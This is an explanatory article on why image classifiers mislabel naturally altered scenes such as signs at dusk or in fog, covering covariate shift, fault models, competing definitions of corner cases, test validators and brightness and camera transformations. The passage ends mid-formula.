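# Real-world corner cases in image classification: how ordinary changes in a scene cause errors, and why retraining does not cover them all

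## How an image classifier learns and how it is tested

An image classifier is a trained function that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Cars use classifiers to tell stop signs from speed limit signs, and hospitals use them to sort scans. Most current classifiers are deep neural networks, and engineers judge them mainly by accuracy, the share of test images that get the right label. A classifier does not always match its test accuracy in use. For example, a traffic-sign classifier might label a 50 km/h sign correctly at noon but label the same sign 80 km/h at dusk, when the driver can still read it easily. The change in light alone causes this error, since nobody has tampered with the sign and the camera and software work as they did at noon.

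Measurements on real roads suggest that errors of this sort are common. Mishra and Lone (2025), in *Benchmarking Nighttime Traffic Sign Recognition with Illumination-Adaptive Detection and Semantic Attribute Reasoning*, trained three classifiers on daytime photographs of Indian traffic signs, then tested them on eight kinds of sign cropped from real night scenes. The classifiers identified 71.6%, 71.8% and 83.7% of the signs correctly. The comparison includes no daytime test, so these figures do not measure a drop in accuracy from day to night. But the same three designs scored between 93% and 97% on the night scenes after training on night images, so the images contained enough information to tell the signs apart.

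### From pixels to a label

A digital colour image is an array of numbers. Each pixel has three, for red, green and blue, and each is usually an integer from 0 to 255. The lecture slides of Stanford CS231n (2025), a university course on computer vision, use a small image of 32 by 32 pixels, which has 32 × 32 × 3 = 3,072 numbers. A classifier with ten classes turns these numbers into one score per class, and the class with the highest score becomes the label. If the light on the scene fades and the camera does not compensate, nearly all of the numbers change, although the object is the same.

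The simplest way to get a score is to multiply every number in the array by a weight and add up the results, with a separate set of weights for each class. For the small image, that takes 30,720 weights, plus one constant per class. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) explains why this works badly for photographs. Because each pixel value has one fixed weight per class, brightening a given pixel always moves the score for "dog" in the same direction, whatever the rest of the picture looks like. But a bright pixel may belong to a white dog or to the snow behind a black one, and only the surrounding pixels show which.

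A deep network gets round this by stacking layers. Each layer takes the numbers from the layer below, forms many weighted sums of them, and passes each sum through a simple nonlinear function. The most popular choice is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. With a single layer between image and scores, the whole calculation is:

h = max(0, W₁x + b₁)

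s = W₂h + b₂

Here x is the image written as one long list of numbers, h is the list of intermediate results, s is the list of class scores, and W₁, b₁, W₂ and b₂ hold the adjustable numbers (all called "weights" from here on). The step that replaces negative numbers with zero is necessary because without it, a weighted sum of weighted sums would just be another weighted sum, and the extra layer would add nothing. Practical networks have many more layers and millions of weights.

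One more operation, the softmax, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. It raises the constant e to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of all the results. Scores of 2, 1 and 0 for three classes become roughly 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. People often read these as the classifier's confidence in each label.

### Training and the two kinds of risk

A classifier learns its weights through training, which typically starts from random weights and uses a training set, a collection of images with their correct labels. A loss function measures how bad each prediction is. For classifiers, the usual loss is the negative logarithm of the softmax value for the correct class. In the example with scores 2, 1 and 0, the loss is about 0.41 if the first class is correct and about 2.41 if the third is, so a confident mistake produces a much larger loss than a fairly confident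 right answer.

The training program takes a small batch of images and works out how the average loss would change if each weight moved slightly up or down. It then moves every weight a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, takes the next batch, and goes on like this for many thousands of steps. What it drives down, approximately, is the average loss over all n training images, which statisticians call the empirical risk:

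R_emp(f) = (1/n) × [L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ)]

In this formula f is the classifier, xᵢ is the i-th training image, yᵢ is its correct label and L is the loss. The people who use the classifier care about something else, the expected loss over every image it could meet, with each image counting according to how often it turns up. This is the true risk:

R(f) = E[L(f(x), y)] = ∫∫ L(f(x), y) p(x, y) dx dy

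The function p(x, y) describes how likely each pair of image and correct label is. If L is 1 when the classifier's label is wrong and 0 when it is right, the true risk is the long-run error rate, and accuracy is one minus that rate.

No one can compute the true risk, because no one knows p(x, y). In *Principles of Risk Minimization for Learning Theory*, Vladimir Vapnik treats the training set as the only information available about this distribution. His principle of empirical risk minimisation is to choose the function with the lowest empirical risk, which can be computed, in place of the true risk, which cannot. Whether that function also has a low true risk depends on how well the training images represent all the others. Because the empirical risk is an average, rare images have little effect on it. If one training image in a hundred shows a night scene, the optimiser can choose a function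 that handles night scenes badly with almost no increase in the empirical risk.

### What a held-out test measures

A low empirical risk does not by itself show that a classifier will work on new images. A program that stored every training image with its label would have an empirical risk of zero but might do no better than guessing on a new image. Developers therefore keep some labelled images out of training, called the held-out test set, and measure accuracy on those.

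The reasoning behind such a test is the same as for estimating the average height of a population from a sample of people. As *Dive into Deep Learning* sets out, the error rate on the test set is a sample average, and its typical distance from the error rate in the whole population is

√(ε(1 − ε)/n)

where ε is the population error rate and n is the number of test images. This is never more than √(0.25/n). With 2,500 test images one standard deviation is at most one percentage point, and with 10,000 images two standard deviations fit into the same point. A stricter calculation, which does not rely on n being very large, asks for about 15,000. Any of these numbers is within reach of an ordinary project, and this is a large part of why held-out accuracy became the standard measure.

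The guarantee depends on two conditions. First, developers must not have used the test images to choose the classifier. If a team tries twenty versions on one test set and keeps the best, the score it reports will be partly due to luck. Second, the test images must come from the same distribution as the images the classifier will process in use. For errors like the one at dusk, the second condition is the important one. As a sample grows, its average approaches the average of the population it came from, so collecting more test images from a different population gives a more precise estimate of accuracy on that population, not of accuracy in use.

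Developers can easily overlook a classifier's faults because they commonly gather one pool of images, shuffle it, and split it into a training set and a test set. The two sets then resemble each other, even if neither resembles real road scenes. *Dive into Deep Learning* describes a company that trained a roadside detector partly on scenes from a game-rendering engine. The detector did very well on test scenes from the same engine but failed in a real car, because the engine had drawn every roadside with the same texture and the detector had come to rely on it. The test scenes had that texture too, so they could not expose the fault.

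A test set can also come from the right roads but differ in form from the data a system processes in use. *Beyond Benchmarks* (Mishra, Tailor and Lone, 2026) compared traffic-sign systems on still images and on the streaming video from which a benchmark's images had come. Their scores on the measure used, mAP@50, were 20 to 30 percentage points lower on video, where blur, glare and partly hidden signs vary from one frame to the next. Because mAP@50 covers finding the sign in the frame as well as naming it, not all of the loss is misclassification. The gap still gives an idea of how much a benchmark score can overstate performance on a moving vehicle.

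### A worked example with day and night images

The training distribution is the mix of images, with their frequencies, from which the training set was drawn. The deployment distribution is the mix the classifier receives in use. A test set split off from the same pool as the training set follows the training distribution.

Suppose a sign classifier is right on 99% of day images and 60% of night images. Its training and test sets come from a pool in which 1% of the images were taken at night. Vehicles using the classifier do 30% of their driving at night and encounter signs at the same rate day and night. These figures are invented to keep the arithmetic simple. For 10,000 images from the pool and 10,000 from the vehicles, the expected counts are as follows.

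| | Test set, 1% night | Use, 30% night |
|---|---|---|
| Day images | 9,900 | 7,000 |
| Errors on day images | 99 | 70 |
| Night images | 100 | 3,000 |
| Errors on night images | 40 | 1,200 |
| Total errors | 139 | 1,270 |
| Accuracy | 98.6% | 87.3% |

The classifier's accuracy is 98.6% on the test set but 87.3% in use, where its error rate is about nine times as high. Chance in the choice of test images cannot explain this gap of 11.3 percentage points. At an error rate of 1.4%, the standard deviation of the measured accuracy for a test set of 10,000 images is only about 0.12 percentage points. A test set ten times as large, drawn from the same pool, would also give an accuracy close to 98.6%.

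The classifier has the same weights in both columns and the same accuracy in each kind of light. Only the proportions of day and night driving differ. Each additional percentage point of night driving lowers overall accuracy by 0.39 points, because accuracy is 39 points lower at night than by day. The test set had the same weakness, with night images making up 1% of the total and 29% of the errors, but the overall average didn't show it. Reporting night accuracy separately would have helped, though the figure would have been imprecise, since an estimate from 100 images has a standard deviation of about five points.

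This kind of mismatch has a name, covariate shift. The images differ between training and deployment, while the rule that links an image to its correct label stays the same. In symbols:

p_train(x) ≠ p_deploy(x), but p_train(y | x) = p_deploy(y | x)

The first part concerns how often each image x occurs, and the second concerns the correct label y for a given image. *Efficient and Provable Algorithms for Covariate Shift* (2025) traces the idea to a paper by Shimodaira from 2000. A change in the share of night driving fits the definition, because a stop sign has the same correct label at any hour. If a country gave an old sign shape a new meaning, the change would not fit, because the correct label for the same image would change and the old labels would be wrong.

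The second half of the definition matters because no learning method could cope if the rule could change in any way. The images in use might look exactly like the training images while every "cat" now counted as a "dog". Under covariate shift the correct labels stay the same, so a classifier that was right on every image, by day and by night, would score 100% under either distribution. The shift lowers accuracy by making the images that the classifier already got wrong more frequent.

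Daytime can be harder than night for some systems. *Multi-Modal Traffic Sign Detection with Semantic Attributes for Autonomous Driving* (2026) describes a system that missed 0.17% of signs at night and 0.67% by day. Traffic signs reflect headlights and so stand out against a dark background, and slower driving at night gives the camera more frames of each sign. The true night figure may be higher, according to the paper, because people checking the results also have trouble spotting distant signs in the dark. Missing a sign is also a different error from misnaming one. Still, the result is a reason not to rely on a scene's appearance to predict which conditions a system will handle badly.

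### Why such errors can pass unnoticed

The softmax value does not reliably fall when a classifier meets an image it cannot handle well, because it only compares the class scores with one another and need not match the chance of being right. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025) found in *Beyond Overconfidence* that older networks were too confident on ordinary images and became more so as image quality fell, while several newer networks were too cautious on ordinary images and had confidence that better matched their accuracy on altered ones.

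A network also has no written specification to check against, because it learns its decision rules from the training data and stores them in millions of weights that no one can read as rules. Pei, Wang and colleagues, in *Bringing Engineering Rigor to Deep Learning*, compare writing a full specification for a network to writing one for the human brain. Testers can check ordinary software against a statement of what it should do. For a sign classifier, that statement would have to define, in terms of pixel values, what makes an image a stop sign in every light and from every angle, and nobody knows how to write it. Developers test with labelled images instead, so conditions missing from those images go unchecked.

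## What counts as a real-world corner case

Engineers took the term "corner case" from software and hardware testing, where it often means a rare combination of input values. Researchers who test neural networks now use it in several conflicting ways. For natural errors like the one at dusk, a workable definition of a real-world corner case is a naturally occurring image that a person can still recognise but the classifier gets wrong, even though it was trained on that class. Wu and colleagues already used the phrase in *Deep Validation* (2019), a paper on detecting such images while a classifier runs.

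To check for corner cases, a tester needs a fault model, which is more exact than this description. It specifies which faults count, what triggers them, and which parts of the system the tester assumes are working.

### The fault model

Take a classifier f and an image x whose correct label is y. Let T be a label-preserving change, meaning a change to the scene or the image that leaves the correct label as it was. T has a setting θ, for instance how far the light has faded or how many degrees the camera has tilted, and Θ is the range of settings that occur in practice. The fault shows when

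f(x) = y, but f(T_θ(x)) ≠ y for some θ in Θ

provided that y remains the correct label of T_θ(x) for every θ in Θ. Suppose θ is the fraction of noon light that is left, and Θ runs from 0.2 to 1. If the classifier labels a 50 km/h sign correctly at 1, 0.8 and 0.6 but answers "80" at 0.4, the fault shows at 0.4.

The classifier must get x right so that the error can be attributed to the change. If it also mislabelled the sign at noon, testers could not blame the fading light. The definition therefore requires a pair of images. In a laboratory, testers can produce both by photographing the same sign at several hours or darkening a stored image digitally. A car on the road records only one, so testers have to assume that the classifier would have been right in better conditions.

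Because the formula counts any image that the classifier mislabels "for some θ", it can also make a classifier look worse than its error rate does. Suppose testers try 20 brightness levels on each of 1,000 images, and the classifier mislabels every image at exactly one level. All 1,000 images expose a fault under the formula, but the error rate over the 20,000 trials is only 5%. Counting the images that expose faults is useful for finding weaknesses. To estimate how often a car will mislabel signs, testers need the error rate, weighted by how often each brightness level occurs.

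Dunn, Pouget and colleagues (2021), in *Exposing Previously Undetectable Faults in Deep Neural Networks*, set up nearly the same model for software testing. They write O(x) for the correct label of an image, where O stands for "oracle", and a test fails when the classifier's label differs from O(x). Developers don't have a program that computes O(x); if they did, they would not need to train a classifier. Paying people to label every new test image is too expensive. Testers therefore usually start from an image that a person has already labelled and limit the change so tightly that the correct label must stay the same. Dunn and colleagues call this limit a similarity constraint, and it corresponds to Θ.

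### What the model assumes

The fault model makes four assumptions, and each one excludes a kind of error that needs a different remedy.

In a real-world corner case, the classifier's weights are those that training produced, and the processor and camera work as designed. A failing memory chip can also cause a wrong label, by flipping a bit in a stored weight. Engineers can distinguish the two by running the same image through an intact copy of the classifier, which will repeat a corner-case error but label the image correctly if a flipped bit caused the error.

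In a real-world corner case, the correct label is on the classifier's list. When electric scooters first appeared on city streets, a classifier with labels only for cars, bicycles and pedestrians could not label them correctly, however clear the picture, until developers added a class. The boundary between a corner case and a missing class is not always sharp, because a stop sign with unusual lettering belongs to a known class even if the training set has nothing like it.

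Real-world corner cases come from ordinary changes in a scene, such as fog on a road, that nobody chose in order to cause an error. They differ from adversarial examples, which are images that someone has altered on purpose to cause an error, often by changing pixel values so slightly that people do not notice. In *Inspect, Understand, Overcome*, a survey of safety methods for neural networks, Houben, Abrecht and colleagues (2021) separate robustness to such attacks from robustness to common disturbances such as weather and noise. They suggest that attacks may be more of a security issue than a safety issue, and call robustness to common disturbances highly relevant to safety.

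Finally, a person can still read the recorded image. If snow covers half of a speed limit sign and nobody can tell from the picture whether it shows 30 or 80, a wrong answer is weak evidence of a flaw in the classifier. A sign that a driver can read through the windscreen also fails this condition if the camera records only a grey smear, because no classifier could recover the number from the image alone.

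### Fault, error and failure

Specialists in dependable computing distinguish between failures, errors and faults, terms that many people use interchangeably. *Basic Concepts and Taxonomy of Dependable and Secure Computing*, by Avižienis, Laprie and colleagues, defines a failure as an event in which the service a system delivers departs from correct service. An error is the part of the system's state that may lead to a failure. A fault is the judged or supposed cause of an error. It is active while it causes an error and dormant otherwise.

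In the sign classifier, the fault is present but dormant at noon. At dusk, the pixel values change and activate the fault. The layers then compute some wrong values, and "80" gets the highest score.

Whether a wrong label is a failure depends on where we draw the system's boundary. It is a failure of the classifier, whose service is to produce labels, but for the whole car it is an error in internal state. The car's software might compare the labels from thirty successive frames, or check them against a map, and never act on the wrong one. Avižienis and colleagues point out that many errors never reach a system's external state. An error rate measured on single images therefore can't be used directly as a vehicle's failure rate.

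The scheme also includes external faults, which can harm a system only if it already has an internal fault that allows them to. Dusk comes every day on every road, so it makes more sense to treat the fading light as a trigger than as an external fault, and to look for the fault in the classifier or in the way developers built it.

### Where the fault lies

The error can be blamed on the weights, since the same network with different weights could have labelled the dusk image correctly. Mishra and Lone's results after training on night images suggest that better weights exist. But nobody can single out the faulty weights as a programmer would a faulty line of code, because the same weights produce the right label at noon.

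One could also blame the training data, because without night images, training did not adjust the weights to handle them. But whether the data is deficient depends on where the classifier will work. Every label may be correct, and the same images could be adequate for a camera in a well-lit warehouse.

The specification is a third candidate. Avižienis and colleagues recognise that a system can meet its specification and still fail if the specification did not adequately describe what the system was for. A contract that requires only high accuracy on a held-out test set with very few night images would have this weakness.

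Dunn and colleagues note that a single weight in a neural network need not mean anything to a person, which makes it difficult to say exactly what a fault is or to trace it to one cause. They dealt with this by planting faults themselves. For example, they trained one classifier on a biased set of pictures so that it told palaces from castles by whether the sky was clear or cloudy. They then used a generative network, which produces images, to alter correctly labelled pictures until the classifier changed its label. The sky had changed in the direction expected from the planted fault in 67% of the tests that started from a palace and 73% of those that started from a castle. With another classifier, meant to tell coffee mugs from cups by the side the handle was on, the planted fault was visible in only about 15% of tests.

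They then tested EfficientNet-B4, a leading classifier of the time, without planting anything. For each pair of classes, they found at least 200 images that it misclassified, but they could no longer describe the fault in a simple sentence like the one about the sky. They concluded that the network relied on features that people have no name for.

The same study offers a more modest way to tell faults apart, by treating two failures as the same fault if the same repair removes both. Dunn and colleagues took two networks that other researchers had trained to withstand tiny pixel changes. On tests built against EfficientNet-B4, they correctly labelled 56% and 53% of the images with tiny pixel changes, but only 27% and 24% of those in which the generative network had altered visible features such as shape or background. On tests built against an older network, ResNet50, the gap was smaller,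 at 36% and 32% compared with 25% and 22%. Training a network to withstand tiny pixel changes thus seems to repair a somewhat different set of faults from those exposed by visible changes. Both kinds of image were produced by a search, so the comparison does not directly test natural errors.

For practical testing, testers only need to define the fault by the classifier's behaviour, as in the formula, and can leave the cause open until they see which repair helps.

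### Hazards without a breakdown

*Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (ISO 21448, 2022) is a car industry standard that covers hazards arising from "functional insufficiencies" even though nothing has broken. These can be gaps in the specification of what the vehicle should do, or a component whose own specification or performance is inadequate. A classifier that mislabels signs at dusk with every part in working order has a performance insufficiency. If the specification never required it to work at dusk, the specification is insufficient too.

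The exclusions listed in the Swedish edition of the same standard, SIS's *Vägfordon — Säkerhet i den avsedda funktionaliteten*, include cybersecurity threats and faults covered by ISO 26262, a separate series of standards on malfunctioning vehicle electronics. These two exclusions closely match the fault model.

ISO 21448 differs from the fault model in other respects. The standard is about risk, so a mislabelled sign matters only if it could lead to a hazard. A car that mistakes a 50 km/h sign for an 80 km/h sign might speed up, but the same mistake would be harmless in a car whose software ignores speed signs. The standard is also broader in that it includes reasonably foreseeable misuse by drivers, and its definition of an insufficiency does not require the object to belong to a known class. A car that cannot cope with an unfamiliar kind of vehicle could therefore come under ISO 21448,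 even though the fault model excludes that case.

### Four rival definitions

**Any error.** Houben and colleagues count any input that leads to unexpected or incorrect behaviour as a corner case. For a classifier, incorrect behaviour means

f(x) ≠ y

They prefer this definition to the older one, a rare combination of input values, and note that rarity is not necessarily what makes a corner case. Testers can apply the definition to any labelled test set, but on its own it also includes attacks, hardware faults and objects of unknown classes. Applying it also requires the correct label, which a car does not have when it passes a sign.

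**Error under a small perturbation.** Ouyang, Sanz Marco and colleagues (2021), in *Corner Case Data Description and Detection*, define the set of corner cases as the images for which

f(x + δ) ≠ y, with 0 < |δ| ≤ ε

Here δ is a small change to the pixel values and ε is its maximum size. The set includes images that the classifier already mislabels and images that it labels correctly but would mislabel after a slight change. If δ may be any small change, an attacker can often find one that causes an error even on an image with a confident label, so a generous ε would include much of an ordinary test set. Most natural changes, however, are too large to qualify. Fog alters nearly every pixel, often by a lot, so a clear photograph can fall outside the set even if the classifier would mislabel its foggy version. In their experiments, Ouyang and colleagues measured detection only on images that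 the classifier had mislabelled, in effect using the simpler definition.

**High weighted loss.** Another definition starts from how uncertain the prediction is and how much a mistake would matter. Each image gets a score:

S(x) = min over ŷ of Σ_y p(y | x) × w(x, y, c) × L(ŷ, y)

and it is a corner case if S(x) is above a threshold τ that the developers choose. In the formula, ŷ is the label that the classifier could give, p(y | x) is the probability that y is the correct label, L is the loss, and w is a weight for relevance. The weight can depend on the context c, such as the distance to the object, so that a nearby pedestrian counts for more than a distant one. If L is 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one, and the weight is the same for every label, the score reduces to w × (1 − the largest probability).

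No one knows the true probabilities during use, so in practice the score uses the model's own estimates. It can then be computed without the correct label, but it will be low when the classifier is confidently wrong. Using the true probabilities would not solve this, because a sign that everyone can read has nearly all its probability on one label, which puts the score near zero whatever the classifier does. Schmidt, Körner and Günnemann (2025), in *A Machine Learning Perspective on Automated Driving Corner Cases*, object that the relevance weights are ambiguous and that the result depends on the specific model.

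**Low density in the training data.** Schmidt and colleagues propose a definition that leaves the classifier out altogether. A new image x with label y is a corner case if

P_train(x, y) ≈ 0

where P_train is the distribution of the training data. They divide such cases into two types. In a covariate corner case the whole image looks unfamiliar, as in fog, but the label is one that the training set includes:

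P_train(x) ≈ 0 and P_train(y) > 0

In a semantic corner case the scene as a whole looks familiar, but one part of it shows something new, such as an unknown animal on an ordinary street:

P_train(y) ≈ 0, P_train(part of x) ≈ 0 and P_train(x) > 0

Taken literally, the formula would make almost every new photograph a corner case, because hardly any are identical to a training image. Schmidt and colleagues therefore estimate density, for instance from the distance between a new image and its nearest training images, measured in a network's internal features. They take this approach partly because lists of difficult scenes depend on who writes them. One earlier scheme classed a traffic jam as an anomaly, although existing automated driving systems from BMW and Daimler operated only in traffic jams.

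### One foggy sign under all four definitions

This example uses invented figures. A photograph shows a 50 km/h sign in fog that a person can still see through. The sign is close to the car, so its relevance weight is 2, and the threshold τ is 0.5. ε is small enough that a slight change flips a label with a softmax value near 0.5 but not one at 0.97. The table shows which definitions would count the photograph as a corner case, depending on the training set and the classifier's answer.

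| Training set and answer | Any error | Small perturbation | Weighted loss (score) | Low density |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fog in training, "80" at 0.55 | Yes | Yes | Yes (0.90) | Yes |
| No fog in training, "50" at 0.97 | No | No | No (0.06) | Yes |
| Fog in training, "50" at 0.52 | No | Yes | Yes (0.96) | No |
| Fog in training, "80" at 0.97 | Yes | Yes | No (0.06) | No |

The photograph is a corner case under all four definitions only if the classifier is wrong, is unsure of its answer, and had no foggy images in its training data. If the classifier is right and confident but had no such training, the photograph is a corner case only under the density definition. That can be a reasonable warning, since the classifier may misclassify the next foggy sign.

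The most worrying case is a classifier that has been trained on fog and still labels the photograph "80" with high confidence. Under the density definition, this photograph is no longer a corner case. Schmidt and colleagues say explicitly that a weather condition stops being a corner case once it is in the training data, and that developers can resolve corner cases by adding samples or altered copies of images. But adding images to a training set does not guarantee that the classifier will label similar ones correctly. In the earlier example of day and night driving, night had a density above zero in the training set, yet the classifier got 40% of night images wrong. A developer who counted only low-density images could have reported that night was no longer a problem.

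The density definition suits a program that has to judge a single image without knowing the correct label. It is unsuitable for counting natural errors, because two classifiers trained on the same images would have the same corner cases even if one classifier labeled them all correctly. The any-error definition, narrowed by the four assumptions of the fault model, is the best choice for counting natural errors. It counts the photograph as a corner case in both situations where the classifier answers "80".

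### When a changed image keeps its label

The fault model works only if T preserves the label. A handwritten 6 rotated by 10 degrees is still a 6, but rotated by 180 degrees it looks like a 9. A classifier that then answers "9" is right, and a test with "6" as the correct label wrongly reports a fault. At some angles in between, people will disagree about which digit it is.

How far an image can be rotated before its label becomes wrong depends on the class. A 0 or an 8 still looks like the same digit after a half turn. A blue road sign with an arrow pointing straight up tells drivers to go ahead, but after a quarter turn clockwise the arrow points right and the original label is wrong. The similarity constraint that Dunn and colleagues describe has to hold for every image, so unless testers give each class its own range, they can rotate images only as far as the most sensitive class allows.

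A darkened sign keeps its meaning, but too much darkening erases it from the image. Suppose the digits on a sign have a pixel value of 40 and the background has a value of 200. Dividing both by 500 and rounding to whole numbers gives zero for each, so the sign disappears. Dividing by 50 gives 1 and 4, which looks black on an ordinary screen, but software could brighten the image and make the number readable again. Testers therefore have to decide whether "a person can read it" applies before or after brightening.

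A limit on the total change in pixel values also fails to define a corner case. Studies of adversarial attacks often measure this change as the square root of the sum of squared differences in pixel values. Dunn and colleagues report that on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, researchers typically cap this distance at 3, while a change of 22 can be enough to turn an image into a different class. But if a dog moves across a lawn, the distance is large and the picture still shows a dog. Every image their own method produced far exceeded the usual cap. In earlier experiments by the same group, people judged that about 80% of such images kept their original label, so as many as one in five apparent faults could be a mistake in the test.

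### Automated checks on test images

Because human checks are slow, researchers have built validators, programs that accept or reject test images. In *Enhancing Valid Test Input Generation with Distribution Awareness for Deep Neural Networks*, Zhang, Keung and colleagues compared four validators with human volunteers. They altered 100 images of handwritten digits and 100 road scenes using three test generators, one of them in three variants. The validators' average accuracy, measured as agreement with the volunteers, ranged from 49% to 77%.

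The volunteers accepted about 84% of the altered digits and 75% of the altered road scenes, so a rule that accepted every image would have done better than all four validators on the digits and three of the four on the road scenes.

The validators wrongly accepted some images and wrongly rejected others. One generator, Sinvad, blurred the road scenes so badly that the volunteers rejected all 100, but three of the validators accepted at least 99 of them. In another test, the volunteers accepted 96 of 100 digits partly covered by a small rectangle, but one validator accepted only 2.

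This is probably because all four validators measure how closely an image resembles the training data. Zhang and colleagues likewise define an invalid input as one outside the distribution that the network has learned. This is the wrong criterion for finding real-world corner cases. An image of a sign in fog can be unlike anything in the training set even though the sign is still readable, and a validator that rejects the image discards a useful test.

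In *DEEPNAQQAL*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues tried to avoid this problem by training a validator directly on human judgements. They call an image valid if it belongs to the task's domain and an expert can give it one of the task's labels. Their validator agreed with people on 98% of altered handwritten digits, 86% of altered house numbers and 96% of altered ImageNet photographs. The best of six alternatives on each set reached 83%, 79% and 95%. GPT-5.1, a general-purpose model given only a written description of validity, reached 78%, 75% and 92%.

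The advantage shrank when the images came from a generator the validator had not been trained on. Average agreement was then 96%, 82% and 93%, and an older validator did slightly better on the photographs, at 94%. For one unfamiliar generator of house numbers, agreement fell to 74%.

The results also come from an easier task than the one testers face. Two people judged each image, and Maryam and colleagues discarded any on which the two judges disagreed, so the borderline cases near the edge of Θ are missing. All the altered images came from pictures of the digit 5 or pizza, so it is unclear how well the validator would handle other classes.

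Even a perfect validator of this kind would not solve the problem of the rotated 6. A person can give the rotated image a label from the list, so the image is valid. But a tester who keeps the original label, 6, would record the answer "9" as an error. To avoid this, the tester has to ask people which digit they see, and discard or relabel the image if their answer differs from the original label.

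## How light, camera position and object movement change the prediction

Short formulas can approximate how light, camera position and object movement each alter an image. Testers use these formulas to alter stored photographs, which takes far less work than driving the same road at every hour and in every season. The formulas also help explain why a classifier's label can change while the object stays the same.

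### Light

A camera sensor measures how much light reaches each pixel during the exposure. If the light on a scene halves and the camera settings stay the same, each measurement halves too. Cameras process these measurements before saving an image, so the saved values do not halve exactly, but testers usually approximate a change in light as

x′ = ax + b

Here x is a pixel's old value, from 0 (black) to 1 (white), and x′ is its new value. When a is below 1, the picture gets darker and loses contrast. A positive b raises every pixel by the same amount, much as haze or stray light in the lens lightens the whole image.

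Suppose a classifier works on images of only two pixels. It computes the score

s = 2x₁ − x₂ − 0.5

and answers "A" if s is positive and "B" if s is negative. For the image (0.6, 0.4), the score is 1.2 − 0.4 − 0.5 = 0.3, so the label is "A". At half brightness the image is (0.3, 0.2). The score is then 0.6 − 0.2 − 0.5 = −0.1, and the label flips to "B".

The label flips because the weighted sum of the pixels halves, from 0.8 to 0.4, while the constant stays at −0.5. Any a below 0.625 would flip it. If the constant were zero, no amount of even darkening could change the label. The same is true of a deep network built only from weighted sums and ReLU steps, because without constants, halving the image would halve every score and leave their order unchanged. Practical networks have constants, so as the image darkens, some intermediate sums fall below zero and ReLU sets them to zero, while others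 stay positive. As a result, the scores for different classes do not shrink in proportion.

Developers can cancel a uniform change in brightness by subtracting the image's average value from each pixel and dividing the result by the standard deviation. For example, a two-pixel image (0.6, 0.4) and the same image at half brightness, (0.3, 0.2), both become (1, −1). But this does not help with a shadow that covers only part of the object. If a shadow halves only the first pixel, the image is (0.3, 0.4), which becomes (−1, 1), the reverse of the original pattern.

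A sensor also has limits. It cannot record anything darker than 0 or brighter than 1, so the formula is really

x′ = min(1, max(0, ax + b))

With a = 2 and b = 0, pixels of 0.6 and 0.8 are both clipped to 1, so the difference between them is lost. Low sun shining into a lens can do this to a whole region of the picture. If people can't read the sign in such an image either, the classifier's error is not a corner case.

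The formula leaves out noise, which is larger relative to the signal in dim light. Light arrives as separate photons, so the number that reaches a pixel varies from one exposure to the next. If the average is N, the standard deviation is √N, which is 1% of the signal for 10,000 photons and 10% for 100. Brightening the picture afterwards multiplies the noise along with the signal. A noon photograph that a tester has darkened digitally has none of this extra noise, so it may be easier to classify than a real photograph taken at dusk.

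Atif, Ceccarelli and colleagues (2023), in *Tolerate Failures of the Visual Camera With Robust Image Classifiers*, measured how brightness and noise affect the classification of traffic signs. They trained three networks on German, Belgian and Italian signs and tested them at brightness settings from 0.1 (almost black) to 15 (almost white), with 1 as the original. Accuracy hardly changed between 0.3 and 1.5 but fell steeply outside that range. Noise did more damage. On a scale up to 5, a noise level of 0.6 reduced one network, Inception-v3, to random guessing on the German signs. The task was fairly easy, because the classifiers only had to sort signs into eight or nine broad categories. Telling a 50 speed limit sign from an 80 depends on finer detail, so it might fail sooner.

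### Testing every brightness level

Testing a classifier at a handful of brightness settings can miss errors at the settings in between. *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) describes VeriVis, a program that can test every brightness setting that gives a different image. Stored pixel values are whole numbers from 0 to 255, so adding 3.2 to every pixel and rounding gives the same image as adding 3. The brightness change b therefore needs testing only at the 511 whole numbers from −255 to 255, and a range of −100 to 100 takes about 200 test images. Similarly, a new value of the contrast setting a matters only if it changes the result for at least one of the 256 possible pixel values, which leaves at most 32,512 settings to test for a between 0.5 and 2.

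VeriVis covers twelve transformations: contrast, brightness, rotation, shear, scale, shift, reflection, a patch that hides part of the image, and four filters that smooth the image or spread its dark or light areas. Pei and colleagues ran it on six classifiers trained on ImageNet, five commercial image-recognition services from companies such as Google and Amazon, and four networks that predict a steering angle from a road image. For the classifiers, they counted a violation each time a transformation changed the top label. Such a change is an error only if the original label was right.

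On average, between 22 and 43 of the 200 brightness settings changed an image's label, depending on the ImageNet classifier. For the commercial services, the average ranged from 25 to 101. Each average comes from only ten images, so these results are weak evidence for ranking the systems. Shifting the brightness by 100 levels also turns many pixels pure black or white, and some of the altered images may be hard for people to classify too.

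When Pei and colleagues smoothed an image more and more, the label from one classifier, MobileNet, tended to change at a certain strength and stay wrong from then on. They found no obvious pattern for brightness, so a tester who checks only the darkest and brightest images can miss errors at levels in between. Their tool, VeriVis, found up to 64.8 times as many brightness errors as a search that followed the slope of the loss, which is the usual way to build adversarial examples.

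Because VeriVis tests exhaustively, finding no violation for an image means that none exists within that transformation and range. Pei and colleagues checked MobileNet on 100,000 ImageNet test images for each of four transformations. On average, only 31.7% of the images kept their label at every setting. MobileNet's ordinary accuracy on ImageNet is about 71%.

### Tilting and moving the camera

Changes in camera position move the contents of an image around. If (u, v) is the position of a point measured from the centre of the image, its new position is

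(u′, v′) = M(u, v) + (p, q)

where p and q are a sideways and a vertical shift in pixels, and M is a matrix of four numbers:

| Change | First row of M | Second row of M | Typical cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation by θ | cos θ, −sin θ | sin θ, cos θ | Camera leans to one side |
| Scale | s, 0 | 0, t | Object is nearer or further away |
| Shear | 1, k | m, 1 | Object moves sideways while the sensor reads row by row |
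| Shift only | 1, 0 | 0, 1 | Camera points slightly to one side |

When the camera tilts sideways by 10 degrees, a point 100 pixels to the right of the centre moves more than 17 pixels, from (100, 0) to about (98.5, 17.4). Points further from the centre move more. If a classifier has learned to rely on a horizontal edge in one place, that edge now appears in a different place and at a different angle.

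Testers can imitate a tilted camera by warping a stored photograph, but they cannot imitate a camera that has moved to a new place. If the camera only turns about the centre of its lens, the same rays of light pass through the lens as before and land on a different part of the sensor. The new image is a rearrangement of the old one, apart from a strip at the edge. If the camera moves sideways by a distance B, an object at distance Z shifts in the image by

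d = fB/Z

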